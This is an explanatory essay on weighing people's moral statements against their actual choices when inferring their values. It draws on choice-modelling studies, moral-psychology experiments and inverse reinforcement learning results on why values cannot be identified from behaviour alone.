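In the election study, Kaiser and Wilson estimated people's attitudes from their reactions before the election, then tested those estimates against the votes they reported afterward. This avoided the circularity that worried Campbell.

This separation works for the attitude, but the study reveals little about cost. Voting for Reagan took no more effort than voting for Mondale, so there was no easy statement to compare with a demanding act. Kaiser and Wilson acknowledge that they had no theory of which reactions should be harder to give, and that a wider range of costs would have been better.

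The Rasch model estimates the cost of an expression from how few people give it. But an act may be rare because it is costly, because few people have heard of it, or because people doubt that it helps. If an analyst calls all of these "cost", the claim that costly acts are rare is true by definition.

Kaiser and Lange (2021), in *Offsetting behavioral costs with personal attitude*, addressed this with an experiment on 183 people. They offered ways to help the environment that differed only in how long people had to wait. Longer waits were a greater obstacle, as the model predicts, and the costs estimated from a standard questionnaire reflected actual costs. Because the researchers set the waiting times themselves, their measure of cost didn't depend on how many people acted.

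The experiment also matters because most of the other evidence relies on people's own reports of their behavior. Saying "I reuse my shopping bags" takes little effort, whether or not it is true. If some people exaggerate both their good deeds and good opinions, the two will correlate even if neither has much to do with how they act. Kaiser and colleagues did not observe behavior directly, but they cite other studies in which similar scales predicted energy use and membership of environmental organizations. That makes it unlikely that the scales measure only a wish to look good.

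Researchers can also test for a common source by changing the attitude and seeing whether all its expressions change with it. Henn and colleagues reanalyzed an eight-month program in which IKEA encouraged customers to live more sustainably, through workshops, newsletters, home visits and a £300 voucher. They measured 29 expressions of commitment to the environment, including reported acts and statements of values, in 81 participants and a comparison group of 152.

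Average commitment among participants rose by 1.75 on the Rasch scale, compared with 0.16 in the comparison group. For someone at the participants' average, the model predicts that a rise of 1.75 would increase the probability of an expression from 50% before the program to 85%. An expression that started at 95% would rise only to 99%, and one that started at 5% would rise to 23%.

The expressions rose together, but they didn't match the predictions very closely. Fourteen of the 29 fell outside the model's 99% interval, six above it and eight below. Henn and colleagues take this balance as a sign of random fluctuation, but it doesn't show that the misses were random, and several have obvious causes. Participants could spend their vouchers on efficient light bulbs, which became more common than predicted. The first survey took place in late fall and the second in summer, when few people need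 to turn down the heating. In both cases the cost may have changed along with the attitude. That is compatible with Campbell's account, but an analyst who can adjust the costs after seeing the results can explain away almost any failed prediction.

Participants had also volunteered for the program, so they may have differed from the comparison group in ways that affected the results. The study supports the idea that a change in commitment influences many expressions at once, but it doesn't show that commitment and fixed costs are enough to explain those expressions.

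### Whose costs?

The Rasch model assumes that acts rank in the same order of cost for everyone. Otherwise, a person's acts wouldn't show how strong their attitude is, because an act that is hard for most people might be easy for them. Kaiser and Wilson expect people within a society to face common costs, but say researchers must check this in each setting.

Urban and Kaiser compared costs across countries, using 20 questions about opinions and reported acts. A model that let costs differ by country predicted answers considerably better than one with the same costs everywhere, although the order of the costs was fairly stable. Differences within a country are harder to allow for. In the German study, 9.3% of respondents gave answers that fitted the combined scale of acts and statements poorly, compared with a conventional tolerance of 5%. Most people's answers were compatible with a common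 order, but the scale could still be wrong about an individual such as Nora.

Latent-class choice models allow attitudes and costs to differ between people. They divide the population into a few classes, each with its own preferences, which are estimated from people's choices. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that each person belongs to each class. Vij and Hess (2026), in *Posterior inference of attitude-behaviour relationships using latent class choice models*, used these probabilities to compare the classes' stated attitudes. Those statements were not used to form the classes, so this comparison also keeps the two kinds of evidence separate.

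One of their datasets covered 2,147 people in the UK who were at least somewhat willing to consider a COVID-19 vaccine. Each made six hypothetical choices among free vaccines, paid vaccines and no vaccine. About 38% belonged to a class that mostly chose to pay, 53% to one that nearly always chose a free vaccine, and the remaining 9% to one that refused vaccination about half the time. The first two classes responded fairly similarly to the risk of infection, but price put off the second about eight times as much as the first.

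The same price can therefore be a small obstacle for one person and a large one for another. This makes Nora's "low concern" harder to interpret, because her scores are in euros. A shopper who cares a lot about hens but badly needs the money might be willing to pay only €1 extra for free-range eggs. The model would give her the same score as a rich shopper who hardly cares.

The vaccine data also include a statement close to a moral verdict, that healthcare should be free for all. Average agreement was 4.51 out of 5 in the class that chose free vaccines and 4.30 in the class that chose to pay. The difference is small, but once Vij and Hess controlled for the other statements, this one distinguished the two classes best. When they used a standard method to condense the statements into a few underlying attitudes, it dropped out because it didn't correlate closely enough with the rest, so an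 analyst who started with that method would have discarded the most useful statement.

This suggests that a moral verdict may be more than an easy expression of the attitude behind a person's other answers. But it doesn't show whether people objected to paying because of the principle or adopted the principle because they didn't want to pay. Vij and Hess say their method finds only associations, and the choices involved no real money.

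Classes can also differ in how carefully their members answer. In a second dataset, 996 Australian employees chose between hypothetical job offers, and the choices of about a quarter showed no reliable response to pay or to the option of working from home. Vij and Hess attribute this class's indifference to remote work to worries about relations with colleagues, which its members expressed more strongly than the other classes did. But those worries don't explain why higher pay made no difference to them. They also agreed fairly strongly with statements in favor of remote work, so some may have been clicking through the survey, and what looks like a distinct set of values could be a low β.

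The cost of stating a moral verdict probably varies at least as much as the cost of acting. Suppose Nora's parents keep caged hens, and condemning cage eggs costs her the equivalent of €3 in family quarrels. She would then condemn them with probability 0.50 if her concern is high and 0.12 if it is low, so her condemnation favors high concern by 4.2 to 1, instead of 1.37 to 1. An observer who assumed the usual cost of 20 cents would badly underestimate how strongly her statement supports high concern.

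Acting can also be easier than condemning. Someone who buys free-range eggs only for their taste may find it easy to pay the extra €2 but see no reason to call cage eggs wrong. If the better taste is worth €3 to her, the model still predicts that she will condemn cage eggs 94% of the time, because it treats everything that makes free-range eggs attractive as a reason to condemn cage eggs, even taste, which is no reason to condemn them.

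Unlike most statements in these studies, Nora's verdict is partly about the cost itself. She says that saving €2 doesn't justify buying cage eggs. If she has low concern, free-range eggs are worth only €1 more to her, so by her own values the saving does justify it. The cost reading can explain why she says otherwise, since she gives up little by saying so, but it implies that her statement is false. Similarly, a runner who stops after a mile because her legs hurt may just have a modest wish to be fit. If she also believes that sore legs are no excuse for stopping, the pain explains why she stopped, but she still thinks she should have kept going.

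## Testing whether one set of values fits both

The cost explanation assumes that one set of values explains both what Nora says and what she buys. Most methods for combining the two kinds of evidence make the same assumption, which an analyst can test with enough data. If purchases are just noisier than answers, or the reverse, people should still trade money against hens' welfare at the same rate in both. So if the rate in the shop differs from the rate in their answers, noise can't be the whole explanation.

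### The Swait-Louviere test

Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere, two consumer choice researchers, published the usual test in 1993. Suppose 200 people choose between cage eggs and free-range eggs in a shop, and another 200 say in a survey which they would choose. In each setting, free-range eggs cost €1 more for half the people and €2 more for the other half.

| Extra price of free-range | Choose it in the shop | Choose it in the survey | Best fit with shared tastes |
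|---|---|---|---|
| €1 | 60% | 80% | 70% |
| €2 | 20% | 40% | 30% |

The analyst starts by fitting a separate model to each source:

log odds of choosing free-range = effect of the free-range label − effect of one euro × extra price.

In the shop, the label adds 2.20 to the log odds and each extra euro subtracts 1.79, so free-range eggs are worth an extra 2.20 ÷ 1.79 = €1.23. In the survey, the label adds 3.18 and each euro again subtracts 1.79, so the extra value is €1.77. The analyst also records the log-likelihood, the natural logarithm of the probability a model assigns to all the observed choices. A value closer to zero means a better fit. The two models have a combined log-likelihood of −234.683.

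The next model fits both sources with one set of tastes, but lets the survey's scale be any positive multiple of the shop's. The best fit predicts 70% and 30% in both settings, with a scale ratio of 1 and a value of €1.50. Changing the ratio doesn't help, because the observed survey percentages are both higher than the shop's, while a different ratio would raise one prediction and lower the other, moving both toward 50% or both away from it. This model scores −244.346.

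The test statistic is twice the difference:

2 × (244.346 − 234.683) = 19.3.

The separate models have four adjustable numbers (two effects for each source), and the joint model has three (two shared effects and the ratio). With this difference of one, the statistic would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time if tastes were the same. The analyst therefore rejects the hypothesis that tastes are the same. In general, the difference in adjustable numbers is one less than the number of shared tastes, so with only one taste there is nothing to test.

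In a contrasting case, 56% and 44% choose free-range in the shop, and 62% and 38% in the survey. The percentages differ, but a scale ratio of about 2 reconciles them exactly, and free-range eggs are worth €1.50 in both settings. Because the test doesn't reject shared tastes, the analyst can then test whether the scales are equal by fixing the ratio at 1. With 100 people in each group, the statistic is only 1.5, so the survey might not really differ from the shop in noise, even though it looks half as noisy.

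### What passing or failing means

A failed test shows that no difference in scale can reconcile the two sources, given the rest of the model. It doesn't show why they differ or which is closer to people's values. The survey may have described the hens' living conditions when the shop's labels did not. Shoppers may have bought their usual box out of habit, or respondents may have wanted approval. People may also really give hens more weight when they answer questions than when they pay.

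The result also depends on what the analyst counts as a taste. In the example, an extra euro has the same effect in both settings, and only the effect of the free-range label differs. An analyst who gave each source its own baseline preference for free-range eggs, as Morikawa and colleagues did for rail and bus, would fit all four percentages exactly, and the test would detect no difference. Separate baselines make sense if they reflect a quirk of the survey, such as a habit of agreeing to whatever is new. But Nora's baseline includes her concern for hens, which is what the observer wants to learn about.

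Passing is weak evidence if the sample is small. With ten people in each group instead of 100, the percentages in the table would give a statistic of 1.9, too low to reject shared tastes. What people already do may also influence their answers. Bhat and Castelar point out that a respondent may favor their real choice in a survey to justify it, or turn against it out of frustration, as a bus passenger with no alternative might when asked about a new train. If Nora answers the survey to justify her shopping, her answers will agree with it whatever she values.

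This influence is hard to measure because stable differences between people look much the same. Someone who likes trains will choose them in life and in a survey, even if the first choice has no effect on the second. Bhat and Castelar therefore recommend estimating noise, personal differences and the influence of past choices together. However, Davis, Burton and Kragt repeat a warning that models which allow for differences in both scale and tastes may still fail to separate the two.

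To run the test on moral verdicts, a researcher would have to ask about several trade-offs, because a single verdict at a single price doesn't reveal a rate of exchange. Nora could say whether buying cage eggs is wrong if it saves 50 cents, €1, €2 or €5, and the researcher could then compare the rate her answers reveal with the rate implied by her purchases.

### Keeping the traits and dropping the shared preferences

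In a November 2026 revision of *Combining stated and revealed preferences, matched and unmatched* (2025), Méango, Henry and colleagues make a weaker assumption. They allow people's answers and acts to follow different preferences, and assume only that the same personal traits drive both. In their example, one job seeker reports a 90% chance of accepting a job whatever it offers, and another reports 90% if the pay is high and 10% if it isn't. Both may exaggerate how willing they are to work, but their answers still show that the second is more sensitive to what a job offers.

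The analyst therefore uses the answers to sort people into groups, then looks at real choices to find out what each group does. This helps when a hidden trait affects both people's circumstances and their decisions. For example, if workers who fall ill were already less attached to their jobs, simply comparing them with healthy workers would exaggerate the effect of illness.

Suppose half of all workers say they would keep working if they became ill, and the other half say they might stop. In the first group, 5% of healthy people and 15% of ill people are out of work two years later. In the second, the figures are 30% and 50%. Suppose also that 80% of the ill and 40% of the healthy come from the second group. Overall, 43% of ill people and 15% of healthy people are then out of work, a gap of 28 percentage points. But the gap is 10 points within the first group and 20 within the second. Since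 the groups are equally large, the average effect of illness is 15 points.

Méango and colleagues applied the method to the Health and Retirement Study, a long-running American survey. In 2016, some participants estimated how likely they were to be working for pay in two years if their health was good, and how likely if it was poor. The 2018 survey recorded their actual health and work. The analysis covered people aged 50 to 65 who were in the labor force in 2016, about 880 of whom had both answers and outcomes. The table gives the estimated effect of poor health on the chance of being out of work, in percentage points.

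| Evidence | All | Aged 50 to 59 | Aged 60 to 65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated answers | 24.2 | 24.0 | 24.9 |
| Actual choices | 15.8 | 18.2 | 10.8 |
| Actual choices, comparing people with similar answers | 13.8 | 16.3 | 11.6 |

People expected poor health to affect their work more than it did. Grouping them by their answers only slightly changed the estimate from their actual choices, so exaggeration in the answers seems to matter more here than hidden differences between ill and healthy workers. Méango and colleagues caution that this conclusion depends on their assumption about traits, and that the similarity of the last two rows does not confirm it. The combined estimate for the older group is also too imprecise to rule out no effect.

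Noise doesn't explain the exaggeration well. People predicted a 14.3% chance of being out of work if they were in good health, close to the 15.2% estimated from actual choices. For poor health they predicted 38.5%, compared with an estimated 31.0%. Extra noise would have pulled both predictions toward 50%, but only the prediction for poor health was closer to 50%. Missing context is a better explanation, since most participants were in good health and had to imagine being ill. They may also have underestimated how much they would need the money.

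The method works best when the same people provide both kinds of evidence. When Méango and colleagues treated the answers and outcomes as coming from different people, linked only by gender, they could say only that the effect was probably between 4 and 23 points. Lusk's figures for California's voters and shoppers have the same weakness.

The method also needs answers that distinguish people finely. Méango and colleagues prove that answers that only sort people into broad groups add nothing to what real choices reveal, except where everyone in the same group and circumstances makes the same choice. Learning more from such answers requires further assumptions, such as that people who report a higher chance of doing something are more likely to do it. Answers of "wrong" or "acceptable" sort people into very broad groups. The method also fails if people who don't care about hens condemn cage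 eggs to win approval, because their answers would be the same as those of people who do care.

Even when the method works, it estimates only what people would do. Nora's verdict could help predict how she would respond to a lower price, but the method gives no reason to follow her verdict when it conflicts with her purchases.

### Money against another person's pain

In *What we say and what we do*, FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012) studied a choice that, unlike most retirement decisions, is plainly moral. They gave each participant £20 and told them that another person would receive 20 electric shocks. Participants could pay up to £1 to weaken each shock, and the full £1 prevented it. At the end, they could multiply whatever they had left by a random number of up to ten, so they could take home as much as £200.

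The researchers tried hard to make this believable. Participants met the other person, who was secretly working with the experimenters, and felt a mild shock themselves. They then watched videos of the person's hand reacting to each shock. The videos showed real shocks recorded in an earlier session. The researchers excluded four participants who had serious doubts about the setup.

The 20 people who faced the real choice kept £12.52 on average, and every one of them kept something. Another 26 people read a short description and said they would keep £1.53 on average. In a separate survey of 88 people, 74% had predicted that participants would keep less when the shocks and money were real.

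Noise can't explain this gap, because random errors would have spread out the hypothetical answers, and nearly everyone gave the same one. But the two groups had different options. The hypothetical group could only say that they would spend their £20 to stop all the shocks or that they would keep it, while those making the real choice could spend any amount on each shock. The hypothetical group's reported average and spread are exactly what would result if 24 people gave up everything and two kept everything. Someone who would really spend £7.50 couldn't give that answer, and may have said they would give it all.

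FeldmanHall and colleagues then tested how much context mattered, using three more hypothetical versions. In the first, 63 people read a fuller description. In the second, 18 people worked through all 20 decisions on a computer. In the third, which was almost identical to the real experiment, 15 people met the other person and felt the sample shock, but the money and later shocks were imaginary and there were no videos. The amount of money people kept rose with each version, and in the third it did not differ significantly from the amount kept in the real experiment (p = 0.91).

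This is difficult to explain by cost alone, because people kept about as much imaginary money as real money, even though they gained nothing by keeping the imaginary money and lost nothing by giving it up. However, the comparison is small. If the amounts varied as much in both groups, a true difference of about £3 in either direction could easily have gone unnoticed. The results favor missing context, including options left out of the written question, over a reluctance to pay that appears only when the money is real.

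FeldmanHall and colleagues asked people what they would do, not what would be right, so their results are weaker evidence about whether people have different values when they judge and when they act. Someone who kept £12 in the near-real version might still have said that a decent person would give it all up. The experiment compares predictions with conduct, and a person's prediction can come to match their conduct without any change in what they judge to be right.

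### Five mice or one

*Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets, 2018) came closer to comparing what people judge right with what they do. Students at Ghent University first rated how morally appropriate it would be to harm one person to save several, in ten imaginary dilemmas. One or two weeks later, 192 of them came to a laboratory and saw two cages connected to a shock machine, with five mice in one and one mouse in the other. In 20 seconds the five mice would get a very painful shock, unless the student pressed a button to redirect it to the single mouse. No mouse actually received a shock. Another 83 students rated the ten dilemmas and then only imagined the choice about the mice.

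In the real version, 16% of students let the five mice be shocked, compared with 34% in the imagined version. Among students given the imagined version, those who had approved more strongly of sacrificing one to save several were more likely to say they would press the button. Each extra point on the five-point approval scale multiplied the odds by 2.14. Among students facing real mice, each point multiplied the odds of pressing it by only 1.35, which was not statistically significant.

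The difficulty of acting doesn't easily explain this gap. If actively hurting a mouse is harder than saying one would, fewer students should have pressed the button when the mice were real, but more did. One could reply that watching five mice suffer is also hard, and harder when the mice are real. But without an independent measure of how hard each option is, that reply could explain a gap in either direction.

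Noise is a more plausible explanation here than it was with the shocks and money, because most students pressed the button in both versions and the imagined answers are closer to 50%. The log odds of pressing were 1.66 with real mice and 0.66 with imagined ones, so the gap would disappear if real choices had 2.5 times the scale. But then the students' moral ratings should also have had 2.5 times as much effect on the log odds of a real choice as on those of an imagined one. Each point would multiply the odds of a real choice by about 6.7, well above the 1.35 the researchers found. This rough version of the Swait-Louviere test makes shared tastes look doubtful, but the estimate from the imagined version is imprecise, and chance could explain the mismatch.

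Evans and Brandt (2019) raised the related objection that a significant result in one group and a nonsignificant result in another don't show that the groups differ. When they tested the difference directly, it was not significant. In their reply, Bostyn and Roets (2019) acknowledged that the study was much too small for that test, with less than a 50% chance of detecting even a medium-sized difference. They still thought it somewhat more likely than not that moral ratings predict imagined choices better than real ones.

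The students' ratings predicted little about what they would do, but did predict how they felt about the real decision. Those who approved more of sacrificing one to save several felt less doubt and discomfort and, if they pressed the button, pressed it sooner. It's also unclear how real the situation seemed to the students, who said afterward that they had been, on average, 55% sure that no mouse would get a shock. Leaving out the most skeptical students didn't change the main results.

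### Human recipients and lost bonuses

A later study, *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, replaced the mice with people. In two experiments, 794 participants could let two people receive painful but safe shocks or redirect the shock to a third person. This time the shocks were real. According to the paper's summary, answers to traditional imaginary dilemmas moderately predicted the real choices. Bostyn, in *What a real-life ‘trolley problem’ reveals about morality*, calls the connection "only very modest". Both descriptions imply that some link exists, although the mouse study had seemed to suggest there was none.

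Each participant faced the choice twice and saw the first shocks delivered before making the second decision. About a third switched, mainly to share the pain more equally. An observer whose model includes only the number of people shocked would treat these switches as random errors and assign the participants a low β, because the model omits their reason for switching. Other participants said that two people in pain at least have each other, or that they didn't want to be responsible for choosing the victim.

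These reasons suggest that part of the gap between verdicts and conduct comes from comparing an incomplete description of the values with conduct that reflects all of them. A dilemma on paper usually has no earlier round, so a concern for taking turns can't affect the answer. Verdicts and conduct might have agreed better if the researchers had described the first round and asked what would be fair in the second, though this is a guess that would need to be tested.

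In *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas*, Dickinson (2026) replaced the people on the trolley tracks with money. Participants chose which of two groups would lose their $1 bonuses, in 15 situations with different numbers on each track. The 301 participants had answered ordinary trolley problems four to five years earlier. Those who had consistently chosen the smaller loss of life were more likely to choose the smaller loss of bonuses (p = 0.003). Those who had failed to prevent the larger harm were also more likely to fail again (p = 0.035). Both tests were one-sided and planned in advance.

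A connection that lasts for years is hard to attribute to mood or to a wish to seem consistent with recent answers, so it supports the assumption that the same traits drive answers and acts. The stronger assumption of shared tastes has less support. People who scored higher on a test of careful thinking were more likely to minimize the loss when bonuses were at stake, but less likely to do so consistently in the earlier imaginary dilemmas. A change of scale could make an effect larger or smaller, but couldn't reverse it. However, the two studies used different situations, which might also explain the reversal. Dickinson's results also may not extend to choices that matter more, because the stake was $1.

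### Professors who condemn eating meat

Most of these experiments used situations that participants had never faced, whereas Nora judges something she does every week. In *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*, Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust (2014) asked 198 professors of ethics, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other fields to judge the morality of everyday conduct, such as voting, giving to charity and answering students' emails. They compared these judgments with what the professors reported doing and, for some questions, could also check the conduct directly.

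The results for meat are the closest to Nora's case. Sixty percent of the ethicists, 45% of the other philosophers and 19% of the professors in other fields said that regularly eating the meat of mammals was morally bad. When asked about their last evening meal, 37% of the ethicists, 33% of the other philosophers and 45% of the professors in other fields said it had included such meat. The groups differed greatly in their moral judgments but much less in what they reported eating.

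Missing context is a poor explanation here, because professors are familiar with choosing what to eat. Difficulty is more plausible, since condemning meat is easier than giving it up. But if the verdict and the behavior express one attitude and each has a fixed difficulty, as in the Rasch model, a group with a stronger attitude should also abstain more. The ethicists' verdicts differed from those of professors outside philosophy by 1.86 in log odds. At dinner, 55% of the professors outside philosophy avoided mammal meat, so the same difference in behavior would mean that 89% of ethicists did, but the actual figure was 63%.

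The cost explanation could still hold if dinner choices are noisy. People skip beef for many reasons unrelated to morality, so one dinner is weak evidence of anyone's attitude, and a lower β for dinners would shrink the expected difference. The professors may also differ in their standards for calling something bad. Ethicists who have read the arguments against eating meat might call it bad at a level of concern that a chemist would not think worth mentioning.

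The remaining possibility is that many ethicists sincerely judge eating meat to be wrong but give that judgment little weight when choosing what to eat. Schwitzgebel and Rust found no single pattern that would show whether this is so. Compared with those of the other professors, ethicists' verdicts were most closely related to their conduct on voting and least closely on charitable giving. Anyone inferring an ethicist's values from both judgments and conduct would therefore need to take the issue into account, since how well the ethicist's words predict their voting would be a poor guide to how well they predict their donations.

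## Why more data cannot fix the weights

An observer who doesn't know how to weigh Nora's words against her purchases might hope to settle the matter by collecting more of both. Suppose the observer keeps the original two hypotheses, watches her shop for years and often asks for her opinion. She buys cage eggs on 80% of her trips and condemns them in 90% of her answers. With β at 1, the average trip subtracts 0.6 from the log odds of high concern, and the average answer adds 0.8. If every trip and answer is a separate piece of evidence,

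log odds of high concern = 0.8 × number of answers − 0.6 × number of trips.

After 100 answers and 100 trips, the log odds are around +20, and the observer is practically certain that Nora's concern is high. After another 100 trips, the log odds are around −40, and the observer is practically certain that her concern is low. More evidence makes the observer more confident, but the conclusion depends on how much of each kind the observer collected. Other values of β only change the proportion of answers to trips at which the conclusion flips.

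In statistics, a quantity is identified if unlimited data would reveal it. There is a general reason to think that the right weights for Nora's words and purchases are not identified, meaning that no method, however clever, could extract them from the data.

### Splitting behavior into values and errors

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask how to infer the values of someone who may be irrational in unknown ways. They describe a person as a reward function plus a planner, which is whatever turns the reward function into behavior, including all the person's skills, biases and lapses. Together the two produce a policy, which specifies what the person would do in every possible situation. They assume that the observer already knows the whole policy, so further observation would add nothing.

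Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof chooses a planner that ignores the reward function and always outputs the policy. So even if we knew what Nora would do in every shop at every price, that alone wouldn't rule out any reward function, including one that favors making hens suffer.

This is worse than the ambiguity that Ng and Russell pointed out. If people never make mistakes, an observer can resolve most of that ambiguity by watching them in enough different environments, but more environments don't necessarily help when people's errors are unknown.

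It also limits what a helper can guarantee. Whatever the helper does, under some reward function the loss is at least half the largest possible loss. A helper who tosses a coin to choose between Nora's two boxes reaches exactly that limit.

### Why simplicity does not pick the right split

Nobody thinks that Nora wants hens to suffer, and the natural reply is that we should prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this doesn't help, because some absurd explanations are very simple. They give three:

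- **Perfectly rational.** Whatever Nora does in a situation scores 1, anything else scores 0, and she always picks the highest score. She wants to buy exactly what she buys and say exactly what she says.
- **Perfectly anti-rational.** Whatever she does scores −1, anything else scores 0, and she always picks the lowest score. She fails at everything she wants.
- **Indifferent.** Every outcome scores 0, and her planner produces her behavior regardless.

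A helper who believed the first account would never see a reason to change Nora's shopping, while one who believed the second would try to stop whatever she was about to do.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of both. For any pair that fits Nora, applying the planner to the reward function gives her policy, so the shortest program for her policy is at most slightly longer than the shortest program for that pair. Each of the three absurd pairs takes only a few more lines to build from her policy, so all three are close to the simplest pair that fits her.

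A sensible account of Nora is probably longer, because it has to specify how large each of her biases is and when it applies. It would have to include, for example, that irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. This part of the argument is informal, and Armstrong and Mindermann call it a conjecture. They also assume a reasonable programming language, since someone could design one in which the sensible account is the shortest.

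Even if the conjecture is false, simplicity doesn't single out the sensible account, because the absurd ones are about as simple. The sensible account's mirror image is also about as simple. In it, Nora wants the opposite of everything the sensible account says she wants, and her planner pursues the opposite of what she wants. The two reversals cancel, and they add almost nothing to the program's length. Counting the program's running time as well as its length doesn't solve the problem either.

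This ambiguity matters more for inferring values than for physics. Any record of physical events can also be explained by absurd combinations of laws and starting conditions, but physicists mostly need the two to predict correctly together. A helper tries to act on Nora's values without copying her errors, so it needs to separate the two correctly even when every way of separating them makes the same predictions.

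### Two accounts of Nora

Speaking is also behavior, so Nora's policy already includes everything she would say, and the theorem covers what she says as well as what she does. Paul Christiano's essay *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* likewise considers a system that observes what its user "says and does" before inferring what the user wants. Sensible accounts are hard to tell apart, even though the three absurd accounts might suggest otherwise.

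Let Nora's concern be any number of euros, instead of just €1 or €3. Suppose that something in the shop, such as habit, pulls her toward the cage box, and that she also wins approval by condemning cage eggs. With both measured in euros and β at 1,

log odds of buying free-range = concern − pull − extra price

log odds of condemning cage eggs = concern + approval − money saved.

The approval term can stand for anything that makes the words easier to say than her concern alone would. To match her behavior at a difference of €2, her concern minus the pull must be about €0.60, and her concern plus the approval about €4.20. Many combinations satisfy both conditions:

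| Account | Concern | Pull in the shop | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| She cares about hens and errs in the shop | €4.20 | €3.60 | €0 |
| High concern, some of each distortion | €3.00 | €2.40 | €1.20 |
| Low concern, some of each distortion | €1.00 | €0.40 | €3.20 |
| She cares little and speaks to please | €0.60 | €0 | €3.60 |

All four accounts predict that she buys cage eggs 80% of the time and condemns them 90% of the time. Their predictions also match at every other price, so varying the price can't distinguish between them.

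There are two equations and three unknowns, because her verdicts added one of each. A third source of data, such as whether she signs petitions, would also add one of each if it had its own distortion. Verdicts help only if the observer assumes something about how they relate to her values. If she never says things to win approval, her concern must be €4.20. If approval is worth at most €1.20 to her, her concern is at least €3. If the value of approval has no limit, her verdicts are compatible with any level of concern.

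The observer could try an anonymous survey. If Nora condemned cage eggs less often there, she might have been condemning them elsewhere to win approval, or she might take anonymous questions less seriously. Most people would choose the first explanation, which assumes, perhaps reasonably, that anonymity removes the wish for approval and changes nothing else.

If we ask her whether her shopping is a mistake, her answer is another verdict with the same problem. Armstrong and Mindermann add that even the order of the questions can change people's assessments of their own values. In a 1974 study of choices under risk, some participants heard an argument and changed their minds about which choice was rational.

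Looking inside Nora's head might help if we knew what each part of her brain represented, but the parts don't come with labels. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who is playing poker against Bob and decides to match his bet. She may want his money and think her cards are better, or she may want to flatter him by losing and think his are better. If Alice were a computer program, its code might show which, but only if the part labeled "probability of winning" really represented that probability.

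Experiments can distinguish some kinds of error, but more observation does not always help. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a user who learns by trial and error which of several options succeed most often, while an observer sees only the user's choices. Suppose an option succeeds 40% of the time and the user mistakes half of all failures for successes. The user then behaves exactly like an unbiased user in a world where that option succeeds 70% of the time. If the observer considers only these two possibilities, watching for longer never changes their relative odds.

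The observer can do better by making a chosen option fail repeatedly. An unbiased user gives up on it, while a user who already believes in the option and explains away its failures tends to keep choosing it. This test cannot identify a user who overlooks some successes but always recognizes failures, because that user responds to forced failures just as an unbiased one does. Intervention therefore helps when the observer already has a good idea of what kind of error to look for.

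### Assuming that people are roughly rational

The most common remedy is to assume that people pursue their values reasonably well. The Boltzmann formula is one version. It rules out the anti-rational and indifferent accounts, but observers can't confirm it by checking how well it fits people's choices. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that a noisily rational model can reproduce any policy that gives every option some chance of being chosen, and that the reward function it implies need not be the person's real one.

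Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out how wrong the assumption can be before it misleads an observer with unlimited data. If the person follows the Boltzmann formula and the observer is wrong only about β, the observer still ranks all courses of action correctly. Any other error in the Boltzmann model removes that guarantee. If the observer needs to identify only the best courses of action, it is enough that the person takes the best action most often in every situation.

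Nora's purchases meet that condition only if cage eggs are the better choice for her. If she cares about hens and chooses wrongly in the shop, her most common choice is the worse one. Her verdicts, treated as choices between the same two boxes, meet the condition only if free-range eggs are better. An observer can assume that she is roughly rational when she shops or when she speaks, but not both, because the first assumption puts her concern for hens below €2 and the second puts it above €2.

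The reassuring result about β also holds only for one source at a time. When Nora's words and purchases conflict, a wrong β for either can still reverse the conclusion about what she values.

### Learning errors where the values are agreed

Another approach is to study people's errors when we already know what they want. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019), Shah, Gundotra and colleagues tested this with 12 types of simulated people moving around a grid toward rewards. Some planned perfectly, while others gave in to nearby temptations, looked only a few steps ahead or misjudged the risk of slipping. Half of the types also chose their moves with some randomness.

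One method trained a neural network on 7,000 demonstrations with known rewards to learn how a person plans, then used it to infer the unknown rewards behind another 1,000. A second method had no known rewards, but its network started out imitating a perfect planner and was then adjusted. The table shows how well a robot would do if it planned perfectly using the inferred rewards, as a share of the best possible result.

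| How the network modeled people's errors | Average result |
|---|---|
| Assumed there were none | 67.0% |
| Assumed the Boltzmann formula | 79.7% |
| Learned them from cases with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learned them, starting from a perfect planner | 86.4% |
| Learned them without that starting point | 2.6% |

The last row illustrates Armstrong and Mindermann's point. When the simulated person planned perfectly, the network without the starting point predicted that person's moves in new grids more accurately than the network with it (72% versus 64%), but the rewards it inferred were almost useless.

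Learning the errors also had a drawback, because the network was only an approximate planner. For people who planned perfectly, an exact planning model scored 98%, compared with 87% for the network trained on known rewards. But the exact model scored only 9% when the person was noisy in a way it did not account for. Shah and colleagues, who tested only simulated people, recommend a middle ground between learning errors from data and building in known biases.

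This approach could resolve the ambiguity in Nora's case. Suppose she thinks two brands of coffee are equally good, but still buys her usual brand half the time when it costs €2.40 more. The pull of habit must then be worth €2.40 to her. If habit has the same pull when she buys eggs, her concern for hens is worth €3 and the approval she gets for condemning cage eggs is worth €1.20.

This depends on Nora making the same errors with eggs as with coffee. Shah and colleagues make a similar assumption and call it strong, since people probably have different biases in different tasks. If Nora buys cage eggs because she is reluctant to spend money on animals, her coffee choices won't reveal that reluctance.

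The approach also needs cases where the person's values are agreed on. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an econometric version that assumes a tennis server wants to win the game, which makes it easier to infer what the server believes. Ghosal and colleagues' calibration of β also requires agreed values, which Nora's case lacks.

### Bounding the damage from a wrong model

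Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, expect that no realistic model of human error will be completely correct, except possibly in very narrow domains. Small mistakes in the model might still do little harm. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, also from 2024, therefore measures how inaccurate the inferred reward function can be when the model is wrong. On its scale, 0 means that the inferred reward function ranks all courses of action correctly, and 1 means that it ranks them in reverse.

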